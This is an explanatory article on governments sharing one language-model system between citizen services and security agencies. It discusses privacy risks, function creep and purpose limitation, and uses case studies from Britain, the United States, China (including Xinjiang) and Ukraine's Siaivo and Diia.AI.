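# One government AI system for both citizen services and security agencies

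## What is shared when one AI system serves both welfare and security

Governments use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, for both welfare and security. Benefits offices use them to explain entitlements to the public and help with claims. Security agencies (police, immigration enforcement, intelligence services and the military) use them to search files and summarise reports. Because separate systems cost more to build, the two sides may share records, stored conversations with the public, a model or a computer platform. The consequences for someone who claims a benefit depend heavily on which of these is the shared layer.

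### How a government assistant works

An assistant starts from a base model, which its developer has trained on broad data for general use. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to text. A ministry can rent a base model instead of training one. According to the help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built its assistant GOV.UK Chat on the same model that powers Claude, the public chatbot of the American company Anthropic.

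The ministry can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as thousands of old decision letters. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so whatever the model learns from the letters stays in it.

In retrieval, software looks up documents or records when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British assistant does this. Its software cuts published guidance into sections, finds those closest in meaning to the question, moves current and authoritative pages up the ranking, and passes the best to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. One filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model runs, and a second checks the answer before the user sees it. An assistant that discusses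 a person's own claim also needs a connection to the register that holds the claim.

Two other parts, the conversation logs and the platform, are easy to overlook. The British team reads the assistant's logs to find faults, which is an ordinary engineering reason to store them. Everything runs on the platform, which consists of servers, user accounts, storage and permission settings, and is usually provided under a contract with a cloud company.

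### One claimant and a police request

In an invented country, the housing ministry runs an assistant for people on housing benefit. Its engineers fine-tuned a base model on 40,000 past claims and the caseworkers' decisions, and connected it by retrieval to the register of current claimants. Ana, a tenant, has told the ministry that she lives alone. She later tells the assistant that her brother has been sleeping on her sofa since he left prison, and asks whether she has to declare him. The police want the brother for a burglary and ask the ministry for help.

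The ministry could give the police its records, including Ana's name, address, income, bank account and declared household. Officers could then search for one person or match the whole register against a police list. In the burglary case, they would find a sister's address but no sign of the brother. If the police send queries instead of receiving a copy of the register, the ministry can count the queries and refuse some. Once it hands over a copy, it permanently loses control of that copy.

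The conversation logs would be more useful to the police, because they contain what Ana never put on a form. She wrote to the assistant as she might have spoken to a caseworker, and she gave information about someone who never used the service. The same issue arises with GOV.UK Chat, a real assistant. It has no access to the personal data people give to other government services, so it has no benefit records to pass on, but it does keep conversations. Under the October 2025 version of the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for *GOV.UK Chat*, clearing the history removes it from the user's device, but the servers keep it for 12 months. The service will share data if the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". That wording leaves some doubt about whether the service could share data simply to prevent crime, or only when a statute compels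 it to.

A better-designed assistant may produce more revealing logs. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk reports from an analysis of logs that an assistant that answers immediately can misread what a person needs. The paper proposes modelling a better assistant on how people listen to each other. An assistant that asked Ana who else sleeps in the flat would give her better advice, but it would also leave a more detailed record of her household on the server.

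If the police instead get the fine-tuned weights, they receive a model that has learned how caseworkers told sound claims from false ones, and they could apply that skill to tenants who interest them for other reasons. They can run the model on their own machines, where the ministry has no record of their questions. They receive no file with Ana's name, but the weights may still contain personal details, depending on what the model retained from training.

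Models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them later. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,000 invented job-application examples. In twenty of them, the answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these numbers almost perfectly while the usual measure of training quality looked healthy. They argue that sharing weights instead of data therefore does not solve the privacy problem, because the weights carry the memorised values. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found the effect in German hospital records, even for names irrelevant to the model's task. In one test, a mid-sized model produced names from the records about five times as often after fine-tuning as before, though some other models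 showed little or no rise.

A careful ministry can reduce this memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a penalty during training that brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. But the ministry has to apply the penalty before it shares the weights, and nothing would oblige it to do so if it had trained the model only for its own use.

The last possibility is that the police share only the platform and base model, with their own accounts and files. Nothing about Ana crosses over, because the base model's developer trained it without the ministry's files, and anyone can rent it. GOV.UK Chat shows how complete this separation can be, since Claude runs inside accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and Anthropic sees neither the questions nor the answers. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA),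 which buys and manages services for other federal bodies, runs a platform called USAi. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* describes the platform as something to scale and share across agencies. FedScoop reported that it offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta at its launch in August 2025.

Using a common platform makes every other kind of sharing easier. If the systems were separate, connecting the police to the housing register would require a technical project, a security review and probably a contract. On one platform, an administrator may be able to do it in a few minutes by changing the permission settings. The same administrators manage both sides' logs, which are kept in the same kind of storage. Fine-tuned models also become easier to transfer to the police, because an adapter (a small set of extra weights that holds the result of one fine-tuning)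 works only with the base model it was made for, and the police now run that base model. A central platform can also make control easier, since one team can record every request and refuse the improper ones. But it removes the delay and expense that used to force someone senior to decide whether to allow the sharing.

### Function creep and purpose limitation

Function creep is the spread of a system or dataset beyond the use for which a government introduced it, usually without a new public decision. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) became the first to analyse it, in *The concept of function creep*. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. The change has to be one of kind, which is what separates creep from innovation, according to the summary in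 The Living Library. People must also fail to notice this change, because each step looks like a little more of the same. For Koops, people who call something function creep are demanding a debate about the change that the small steps have so far prevented.

In the housing example, creep might start with the ministry looking up a few names by hand for a fraud inquiry. The next year, a police liaison officer gets an account to save time. Later the whole force has accounts and uses them to investigate burglaries, and no one can say when the housing register became a police database. If parliament instead debates and passes an act that lets the police search the register for listed offences, the register changes just as much, and Ana may be worse off. But even if the act is unjust or unconstitutional, it is hard to call it creep, because her representatives voted on it, opponents had a proposal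 to oppose, and a court can review it.

Some changes are public and lawful, yet few people would notice them. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly objected that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Bill let ministers create new legal grounds for using data by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that a committee may approve in a 30-minute session. Whether such a change counts as function creep under Koops's definition depends on whether anyone could really have perceived and contested it, and publishing the instrument does not settle that.

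Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, uses the term more loosely, for any unintended use of data for another purpose, in her case criminal records in automated background checks. In the essay summarised in HfG Karlsruhe's *Function creep*, Arif Kornweitz objects to the word itself, arguing that designers make algorithmic systems multifunctional from the start, so creep is how they normally operate rather than a technical accident. The objection fits language models well, since they are sold on their ability to do many jobs. But a government must still decide whether a model should have benefit records, and the fact that it could search them for the police is not a reason to provide them. On AI specifically, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria says in OVIC's *Understanding Function Creep* (2026) that new tools can link information in unexpected ways and infer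 facts that nobody could have drawn from it when it was collected.

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation may not collect data for one stated purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that European data protection law requires the organisation to specify the purpose before it processes any data and to judge each later use against that purpose, with exceptions such as research and statistics.

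The rule is easier to apply to a register than to a model. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, notes that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare a new use with, and that checking compatibility becomes difficult if not impossible once many outside parties can reach the model through an interface. She also explains that a model counts as personal data only if someone could realistically reconstruct the training data from it, in which case merely storing the model is data processing. So whether the housing ministry's weights are legally personal data, and therefore covered by the rule, depends on how much of the training data they memorised, which the ministry can learn only by testing them.

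### The case for sharing and the case against

One reason governments give for sharing data is to reduce duplicated paperwork. *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Data in Government, 2026), by a team in the British government's Office of the Chief Data Officer, describes services that each keep their own version of the same facts, so that people supply the same details repeatedly. It gives the example of small children whose needs go unnoticed because different professions hold different information about them. A shared AI platform can also reduce duplicated spending. GovCIO's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* reports that the American platform lets agencies test models without each paying for its own set-up.

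Fraud and crime are a more direct argument for involving the police. A landlord who claims benefit for tenants who do not exist is stealing from the fund that pays Ana, and the ministry and the police may each see only part of the scheme. Governments also worry about depending on foreign suppliers, and a state that pays for its own model has good reason to spread the cost over as many departments as possible, including defence. Critics of government AI share this worry about dependence. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, counts more than 1,500 British public-sector AI contracts with a reported value of £3.35 billion, warns against relying on American companies, and recommends open-source alternatives. It also proposes that departments seek fresh authorisation whenever they want to repurpose an AI system,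 which would make most function creep an open decision.

Of these worries, deterrence does the most damage to the purpose of the welfare system. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, accepts that limited sharing can cut paperwork and fraud. But in its July 2026 report, described in StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data*, it argues that reusing data for immigration enforcement and police surveillance can discourage people from taking up benefits, using services and paying taxes. This can happen even if nobody misuses the data. If Ana believes that the police read what she types, she may stop asking about her brother, or stop claiming, and the ministry won't get the honest answers it needs to pay her the right amount.

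The British team favours a design in which each organisation keeps its own data and common standards link them, with no central database. The Center argues in the same report that linked databases carry privacy and security risks similar to those of a central one if officials who had no part in collecting the data can search it freely. The two positions are compatible, since the British team also wants a lawful basis and oversight for every connection, but they show that the lack of a central database is weak reassurance on its own.

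Errors become more serious when they pass from a welfare agency to the police. Suppose a clerk mistakenly lists Ana's brother at her neighbour's address. If only the housing ministry has the record, the neighbour has to write a letter and make a phone call. If the police have it too, officers may come to the neighbour's door, and correcting the housing register doesn't correct the police copy. Nicole Bennett, a researcher on migration and data governance, describes in Techdirt's *How The Government Is Quietly Repurposing Everyone's Data For Surveillance* how small discrepancies can lead to lost jobs, refused benefits or wrongful police attention, with no clear way for the person to contest the result. AI adds to the problem when it matches records wrongly or invents a connection, because it presents these errors as confidently as correct results.

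Concentrated power would remain a worry even if every record were accurate and no one's privacy rights were breached. *The Structural Law of Data* (Fahey and Castro Fernandez, 2026) argues that government data is an instrument of power, like money and troops. Officials can stockpile it, transfer it and put it to new uses. American constitutional law places many controls on public money, starting with a default rule that officials can't spend it without permission. The paper finds that officials can, by default, use data without such permission, and it draws particular attention to agencies training AI on sensitive data without express authorisation from Congress. Its prominent recent example is a March 2025 presidential order against "information silos", which told federal agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, in the name of finding waste,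 fraud and abuse.

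## China's 2025 rules for government language models

Seven months after the American order of March 2025 on existing information silos, China's government told its departments to avoid creating "model silos". The phrase comes from *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. The guidelines are meant as a "work orientation and basic reference" for departments at every level. They carry no penalties, and the two agencies expect to revise them as departments gain experience.

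### Thirteen uses on one list

The agencies suggest thirteen uses for large models, in four groups. The first group is government services. A model can answer the public's questions by retrieval from official knowledge bases, much as GOV.UK Chat does. It can pre-fill forms, track applications and help staff review them. It can also match people to policies, using an algorithm to work out who qualifies for a benefit and offer it to them before they apply. Matching needs the most personal information of these uses. To find a tenant who has never claimed housing benefit, the system must already have data on the tenant's rent, income and household.

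The second group is "social governance", an official Chinese term for managing public order and daily life in a locality. The agencies propose inspection patrols, in which models use data from drones, cameras and sensors to check buildings, bridges and gas pipes for faults and to look for "anomalous behavior". They also propose assisted law enforcement, in which officers would record case details by voice as they work, and the system would look for clues, find the relevant law and similar past cases, write a report and recommend how to handle the matter. The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, covers food inspectors and street-trading wardens as well as police, and the agencies never mention the police by name.

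The remaining groups are office work, such as drafting documents and sorting incoming calls, and decision support, such as disaster warnings and policy assessment. Some of these uses also depend on what the public tells the government. A model would mine public feedback to assess policies and analyse people's reactions to an incident to help with emergency response.

### Provinces deploy, counties reuse

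Provinces, and central bodies that have the resources, may buy the computing power, install the models and provide them to the offices below. Cities deploy models under their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use what the level above provides rather than build their own. The agencies say the aim is to set up models in one place and reuse them across many jurisdictions and departments. Each province should also run a single service platform and keep one ledger of its computing power, models and datasets.

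The case for having counties use provincial models is mostly practical. A rural county has few engineers, so a model the province maintains will probably be safer and better than one the county buys. The agencies worry that scattered systems are harder to secure. They also complain that some officials chase novelty, build the same thing twice or repeatedly ask people for the same data.

Under this rule, departments share at least the base model and the platform. They may share more, because the agencies also want departments to build datasets jointly, pool the data that models generate and use feedback from users to improve the models. The guidelines make no exception for enforcement. A county's police bureau and its benefits office are both departments of the county government, so the reuse rule, read plainly, encourages them to use the same model. Sharing a model does not by itself transfer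 any claimant's data, but it makes later transfers easier, so the safeguards in the rest of the guidelines are important.

### Whether the safeguards separate welfare from policing

The guidelines come closest to separating citizen services from law enforcement in their advice on specialised models. For general uses such as question answering, departments should adopt only commercial models that the market has tested and that appear on the regulator's register. For more complex uses, such as assisted law enforcement, departments may train a "vertical" model, adapted to a single field with expert knowledge and specialised data. If the police had their own fine-tuned model, the model that answers pension questions would not learn from their case files. Separate adapters on one base model can achieve something similar. But the guidelines suggest specialised models because the work is complicated,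 and they set no limit on the training data, so a department could train an enforcement model on years of benefit decisions and still comply.

Departments must also grade their data and record its source, type and amount in a ledger. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, the grade depends on how important the data is and how much damage a leak or misuse would do. The housing file of Ana, the invented tenant whose brother the police wanted, would therefore have the same grade whether a caseworker or a detective was reading it. The ledger is more useful because it could show an auditor that a policing model had been trained on housing claims. But the agencies do not list purpose as something to record, so the auditor would have no recorded purpose to compare with the training.

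The same gap weakens the rules on access and logs. Departments should verify users' identities, manage their permissions, keep logs and audit them regularly, but the agencies do not specify who should be refused access to what. If no rule forbids a police account from searching housing cases, an auditor who finds such a search in the log has no reason to object.

One requirement concerns purpose. When a model serves the public, the department must check that its output stays within the "business scope" of the service, so a benefits assistant should not give medical advice. This requirement limits what the assistant tells Ana, but not who can later read what she told it.

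The strictest limits on sharing data protect secrets. Classified information must stay off networked systems, and departments must install "guardrails" to keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models. They must also guard against leaks through aggregation, where many harmless facts together reveal a secret. These limits keep police intelligence out of a model that benefits staff can question, but they do not stop benefit records from entering a police system, because copying an unclassified record to a more secure place breaks no secrecy rule.

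On a generous reading, "sensitive information" includes a claimant's personal details, and the agencies ask departments to strengthen the protection of personal information in the same passage. The agencies don't explain what that protection requires, so the details have to come from other laws.

### The law on sharing records between departments

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. Anyone who handles personal information must have a clear and reasonable purpose directly related to the handling. State bodies do not need consent when their statutory duties make the handling necessary, but they must stay within their legal powers and do only what the duty requires. They must also inform the person, unless doing so would impede the duty. The city of Shenzhen's own data regulations, in the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's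 English text, also require clear purposes and minimal processing.

On paper this resembles the European rule on purpose limitation, but it would give Ana little protection against the police. Investigating a burglary is also a statutory duty, so the police would have a clear purpose of their own, and they could avoid telling her because she might warn her brother. If they went too far, the law would leave it to a higher authority or the data protection regulators to order a correction. The chief regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, co-wrote the guidelines.

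A second set of rules, the Regulations on Government Data Sharing, promotes sharing. It took effect on 1 August 2025, ten weeks before the guidelines appeared. According to *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, a department may not collect data again if it can do its job with data that another department already holds, and existing platforms must join a single national system. Departments also may not invent conditions that obstruct sharing, and whoever uses the data is responsible for its security, according to Xinhua's longer Chinese summary (2025).

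As in Britain, one aim is to cut duplicated paperwork. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) describes a service in Shandong province where people submit their documents once and departments share them. It defines government data as whatever departments collect or produce in their lawful duties, except state secrets and work secrets, and sharing as using another department's data to fulfil official responsibilities. The regulations therefore exclude the same category of information that the AI guidelines protect. These definitions matter for policing because the exception does not cover benefit records.

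Departments can still refuse to share data. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) explains that departments must label each entry in their data catalogues as shareable, shareable with conditions or not shareable, and must give written reasons when they refuse a request. The regulations also forbid the receiving department from using the data for another purpose without the supplier's agreement, which limits function creep after the transfer. If the police obtained an address for a burglary case, they could not use it for immigration checks unless the department that supplied it agreed.

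But the rule applies to the purpose the police declared when they asked, and that purpose doesn't have to be compatible with Ana's reason for giving the ministry her address. The Ministry of Transport's older *交通运输政务数据共享管理办法* (measures for sharing transport data) works the same way. The requesting department states its intended use, and departments normally have to share the data and can refuse only as an exception. A housing bureau's best chance to protect its claimants is the middle label, shareable with conditions. It could give the register that label and release one record at a time, only for requests with a case number. Whether bureaus do this matters more to claimants than anything in the AI guidelines.

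China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the first article of the regulations cites the Personal Information Protection Law. It still predicts that a completed national system will be a powerful tool of control, but it also describes a decade in which departments resisted sharing data, often because they were unwilling or afraid to.

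### What cities have installed

Local governments had started using language models well before the guidelines appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with open weights, so any city could run it on its own servers without sending questions to the company. The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March (cited in Thome 2025, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*). In Guiyang, the first uses were a chatbot for residents, the 12345 hotline for complaints and questions, and a system for dispatching emergency services.

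Shenzhen is the best-documented case. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) reports that the city's data bureau finished installing the model on the government cloud on 10 February and opened it to all city agencies six days later. This arrangement, with one model on one platform for every agency, is very close to what the guidelines recommended that autumn. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that Longgang district had already installed its own copy, which served more than 20,000 civil servants.

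In Futian, another Shenzhen district, services and enforcement already share a system. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* describes 70 AI assistants that handle 240 administrative processes. Some sort residents' requests, and district officials report that sorting accuracy rose from 70% to 95%. Another drafts administrative penalties (fines and orders that officials can impose without a court) within seconds of receiving the record of a case discussion. A Futian official credited the gains partly to 120 million data points the district had gathered over nearly a decade. Each assistant has a named human "guardian" who answers for its mistakes. Guardians can help catch bad drafts, but they have no particular reason to ask where the facts in a penalty notice came from.

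None of this is evidence that police officers search welfare records through a language model. The closest report, Báo Hải Dương's *What is China using DeepSeek for?* (2025), says that Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, was adding DeepSeek to its e-government system and that the police were considering using it to search large amounts of data for clues. The article is a digest in a regional Vietnamese newspaper and reports only what the police were considering, so it is weak evidence even of a plan. It also says that an unnamed county had combined DeepSeek with 230,000 surveillance cameras to look for missing people. In March 2025, Thome knew of no evidence that the authorities were using DeepSeek for surveillance, but thought it highly likely that they would.

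Shenzhen's plans give a better idea of how police use might develop. The Shenzhen government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, an undated list of AI uses in government, sets out 50 projects and the department responsible for each. The social security bureau wants an assistant that advises people on their pensions. The civil affairs bureau wants a tool that listens to child protection interviews, prompts the caseworker with questions and fills in the assessment form. The police want a tool that turns emergency calls into standard incident forms, and an assistant that uses police documents to answer officers' questions.

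Shenzhen plans to run the police assistant on the police's own secure network, with strict permissions, which is more separation than the national guidelines require. This protects police files from everyone else, but the list has no provision to keep welfare files from the police.

Nearly every entry also explains where else the city could reuse the tool. The water bureau's video system, meant to spot trespassers and people who fall into rivers, could quickly extend to the police. The police's emergency-call tool could be reused by ambulance services and the government hotline. These transfers involve software and methods, not residents' records. Still, the planners treat reuse between public services and security agencies as a selling point and decide on it before the first version exists.

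An earlier list, the Shenzhen government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）* (the fourth batch of "City + AI" uses), includes round-the-clock police video patrols, elderly care and a medical insurance assistant. It also includes a request from Longgang's government services bureau, which is not a police body, for software that finds a person in public camera footage from a spoken description of sex, age and clothing. The bureau gives the example of a visitor who has lost a companion in a crowd, and argues that searching without a photograph protects privacy. The software would work equally well for finding people who do not want to be found. The Personal Information Protection Law allows images from public cameras to be used only for public security unless the person consents to another use, so even the use in the bureau's example may be legally doubtful.

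Language models for policing are not new in China. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed before DeepSeek's rise. In a note to its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that many of these governments focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. By March 2026, Alibaba Cloud was presenting the guidelines' four groups of uses as a single market in a sales slide deck, *数字政府2.0* ("Digital Government 2.0", 2026).

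### An earlier system in Xinjiang

China has linked household records to policing before, without language models. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live, police began using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in about 2016. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the platform combined data from checkpoints and cameras with existing records on health, family planning, banking and vehicle ownership. In 2019, after taking apart a copy of the platform's phone app, the organisation reported that officials used it to record details of people's homes and relatives, and that it prompted them to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity.

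Local officials gathered some of this information on home visits, which the government presented partly as help for poor families. Families could not tell which answers would go to the police. According to a government bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the internment camps.

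## Ukraine's national language model for public services and defence

Ukraine's government has said openly that it wants one language model for both public services and the armed forces, whereas China's guidelines avoid naming the police. The Ministry of Digital Transformation is building the model, called Siaivo ("radiance"), with Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. They had not released it by early December 2026, so its civilian and military uses were both still plans. The ministry's working citizen assistant, Diia.AI, runs on a Google model and gives better evidence of how Ukraine keeps citizens' records away from an AI system.

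### Who is building Siaivo, and from what

The ministry and Kyivstar signed their agreement in June 2025. Kyivstar pays for the project and does the engineering, while the ministry gathers data and coordinates outside experts. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reports that Kyivstar will hand the finished model to the state and that the government has spent no public money on this stage. Kyivstar benefits because its platforms will be among the first to use the model, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025).

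The team is adapting Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. Reuters names Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models as other candidates, and reports that the ministry rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Ukrainian news reports differ on whether the team is using Gemma 3 or the newer Gemma 4.

For Siaivo's extra training, the ministry is collecting text from more than 90 institutions, including court registries, educational publishers and regional archives. It is also collecting records of Russian actions during the war, so the same model will be trained on both civil and wartime material. The state archives alone have provided more than ten terabytes, some of which still needs scanning, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до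 навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the ministry was still looking for volunteers to compare machine-read pages with the original scans.

Court files pose the greatest risk to individuals, because a fine-tuned model can memorise personal details, as the experiments on German hospital records showed. Ukraine's public register of court decisions replaces the names of private individuals, so the risk is much smaller if the team uses only the register's text. Four expert committees have binding authority over technical, legal, cultural and linguistic questions, so the legal committee should be able to exclude a dataset.

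The government has been open about the model's military purpose. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's call for names, *Suggest a name for the Ukrainian language model* (2025), Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's AI chief, mentioned defence. More than 136,000 people voted on the name in March 2026 in Diia, the government's app for public services. The ministry's announcement of the result, *Siaivo* (2026), lists public services, business, science, education and defence as fields the model will support. The official description in OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026) puts automating government services and "supporting military technologies" in the same sentence.

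Under Koops's definition, it would therefore be hard to call military use of Siaivo function creep, since nobody quietly added it later. But the public voted only on the name, and "defence" could cover uses as different as translating a repair manual and helping to choose a target. Deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov was more specific, telling Reuters that the military intended to put AI into battlefield management systems that coordinate troops and monitor the enemy.

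### Why Ukraine wants its own model

The most straightforward reason for a national model is language. Commercial models learn mainly from English, and there is more Russian text online than Ukrainian. Roman Kyslyi, who now heads the ministry's AI centre, said in Shevchenko's interview *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* (2026) that Russian propaganda gets into training data because of this imbalance. Bornyakov said people in his home town, Bolhrad, mix Ukrainian, Russian and Bulgarian in a way that existing models struggle to follow. Kyivstar's product chief, Misha Nestor, complained of mistranslated legal documents, which could cost a benefit claimant money.

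Tsvok goes further in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*. He wants Ukraine to have its own "primary source of truth" so that no model casts doubt on, for example, whose territory Crimea is. This is understandable in a country under invasion, but a state that decides how a public assistant answers historical questions could also use it to promote less defensible positions.

Tsvok also expects Siaivo to cost 2.5 to 3 times less than foreign models, but he gives no calculation. Diia.AI currently runs on Gemini, Google's commercial model, at no cost to the state budget because Google provides free tokens (the units of text for which providers charge). Google could withdraw that offer, so Siaivo's cost should be compared with what Ukraine would have to pay afterwards.

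Independence from foreign suppliers has become more urgent for Ukraine since an American government order made Anthropic cut access to powerful models. Kyslyi said the order confirms that sovereignty in AI is "a necessity" (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*). Ukraine will now favour models that it can run on its own servers, whatever country they come from, because a provider cannot switch off weights that Ukraine has already downloaded.

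Military use also requires secrecy. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, calls the military the biggest consumer of Ukrainian AI and says its computing cannot run abroad (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*). The company has agreed with the economy ministry to build domestic capacity, starting with at least three to five megawatts. But data kept in Ukraine is vulnerable to Russian strikes. After the invasion, Ukraine's data went to centres across Europe for protection, according to a Microsoft executive who spoke at the same conference as Komarov. Siaivo's initial training also takes place outside Ukraine, on processors that Google provides, so the army would have good reason to keep classified files out of that stage.

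Secrecy and independence justify running some open-weight model on Ukrainian machines, but they don't require the army and the benefits office to use the same one. Kyslyi himself calls the model "essentially a commodity", and he told Shevchenko that small open models such as Gemma 4 already give decent answers, which improve when developers connect them to the right sources. The army could connect one copy to its manuals and the ministry another to its guidance. Language is the better argument for a common model, because soldiers' reports and pension claims are in the same Ukrainian and teaching it to two models separately would be wasteful. That argument supports sharing a base model, but not records or conversations.

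### No public release and no confirmed military use

The project has missed several deadlines. Pylypiv (2026), in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* ("Siaivo did not rise on schedule"), reports that the partners first planned a version for December 2025 and then an open test in late spring 2026. The target then moved to the autumn. Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"* (2026) summarises an August interview in which Oksana Ferchuk, who heads the ministry, promised a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027.

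By June 2026 the engineers had trained a small model with four billion weights, mainly as practice for the larger and much more expensive one. It went into closed testing, and Litvinova (2026), in *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель*, names the expert committees as the evaluators. The ministry plans to use the full model in Diia.AI, in a tutor for the school app Mriia and in tools for analysing legislation. Ferchuk has said she does not expect the national model to be tied to Diia, but she was asked how people would reach the model once it opens to the public, so her answer may not rule out using it in Diia.AI later.

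There is no confirmed military use of Siaivo either. Ukraine's forces use a great deal of other AI, however. By August 2025 they were using it to analyse aerial and satellite images and to pilot drones, and software from the American company Palantir was helping to analyse Russian strikes. Defence also has its own AI chief (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Komarov's remark about the military's consumption refers to this wider activity. Software that recognises a tank in drone footage does a different job from a language model, so its success is little evidence of whether officers will want Siaivo.

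The ministry's plans for the two sides are nevertheless closely linked. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, which runs to 2030, has one goal that covers both an "agentic state", in which AI systems carry out routine administrative work, and the use of AI in defence and security. The ministry describes defence as the most mature field for AI in Ukraine and wants to turn military solutions into civilian projects. Moving technology from the army to public services is less worrying for citizens than the reverse, but the same teams and habits could later be used to move data from public services to the army.

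### How Diia.AI keeps records from Google

Diia.AI, which the ministry launched in 2025, answers questions about public services and can deliver some of them within the chat. A user can request an income certificate, which appears in their account, or report a home damaged in the war and get help applying for repair money. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) describes a hybrid system, with one part on Diia's own secure servers and the other in Google's cloud, where Gemini processes the language. Data from state registries does not go to the cloud.

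For the income certificate, Gemini would only need to recognise what the user wants. Diia's own software could then find the income in the registry, produce the document and put it in the user's account, without Google receiving the figure. The ministry also strips personal data from queries before they go to Gemini because, as Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro, its staff "don't control those models".

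Software that strips personal data works best on names, addresses and identity numbers. If Ana, the invented housing claimant, wrote that her brother had just left prison and was sleeping on her sofa, the software could remove his name and still leave enough detail for someone in a small town to recognise the family. Diia.AI also filters out harmful or suspicious queries. This protects the assistant from abuse, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions, but does not limit who can later read an ordinary conversation.

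All these measures protect Ukrainians from a foreign supplier. If Siaivo replaces Gemini on state-controlled servers, the ministry's stated reason for stripping queries will disappear, and engineers could let the model read registry data directly. The assistant would probably improve, because it could explain why a particular payment had fallen instead of giving only the general rules. But one government system would then hold both the conversations and the records, and nothing in the current design addresses requests from the police or the army.

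In wartime, sharing an AI system with security agencies could discourage people from using it for public services. A man of fighting age who suspects that conscription officers can read his questions may not ask about his benefits. Someone claiming compensation for a bombed house has to give its location and upload photographs, which military analysts studying Russian strikes might also want. Giving them some of those photographs may be justified, but the ministry would need to decide that openly and tell claimants before it connected the systems.

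The planned AI law may not cover both civilian and military uses. Litvinova reports that the ministry intended to have the law adopted by the end of 2026 and to align it with European Union rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Ukraine copies that exemption, the law will cover the assistant that claimants use but not a separate version that the army adapts for itself. Data protection rules would then have to control any data passed between the two.

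### What an open release would change

Once testing is finished and Kyivstar has handed over the project, the ministry plans to publish Siaivo's base version, the Ukrainian datasets and the tools for further training. Ukraine's plan would let anyone use the published model, whereas China's guidelines encourage departments to reuse a model that a higher level of government supplies.

With open weights, the army would not need the digital ministry's permission or a shared platform. It could download Siaivo, fine-tune it on its own reports and run it on an isolated network, and the ministry might never know. A rule against military use would achieve little, because the army could start from another open model. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, has already adapted Gemma 3 to Ukrainian in its MamayLM models, and people downloaded the first version of MamayLM more than 54,000 times. The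 developers also could not reliably build the limit into the weights, because if they trained Siaivo to refuse questions about targets, someone with a copy could train the refusal out again.

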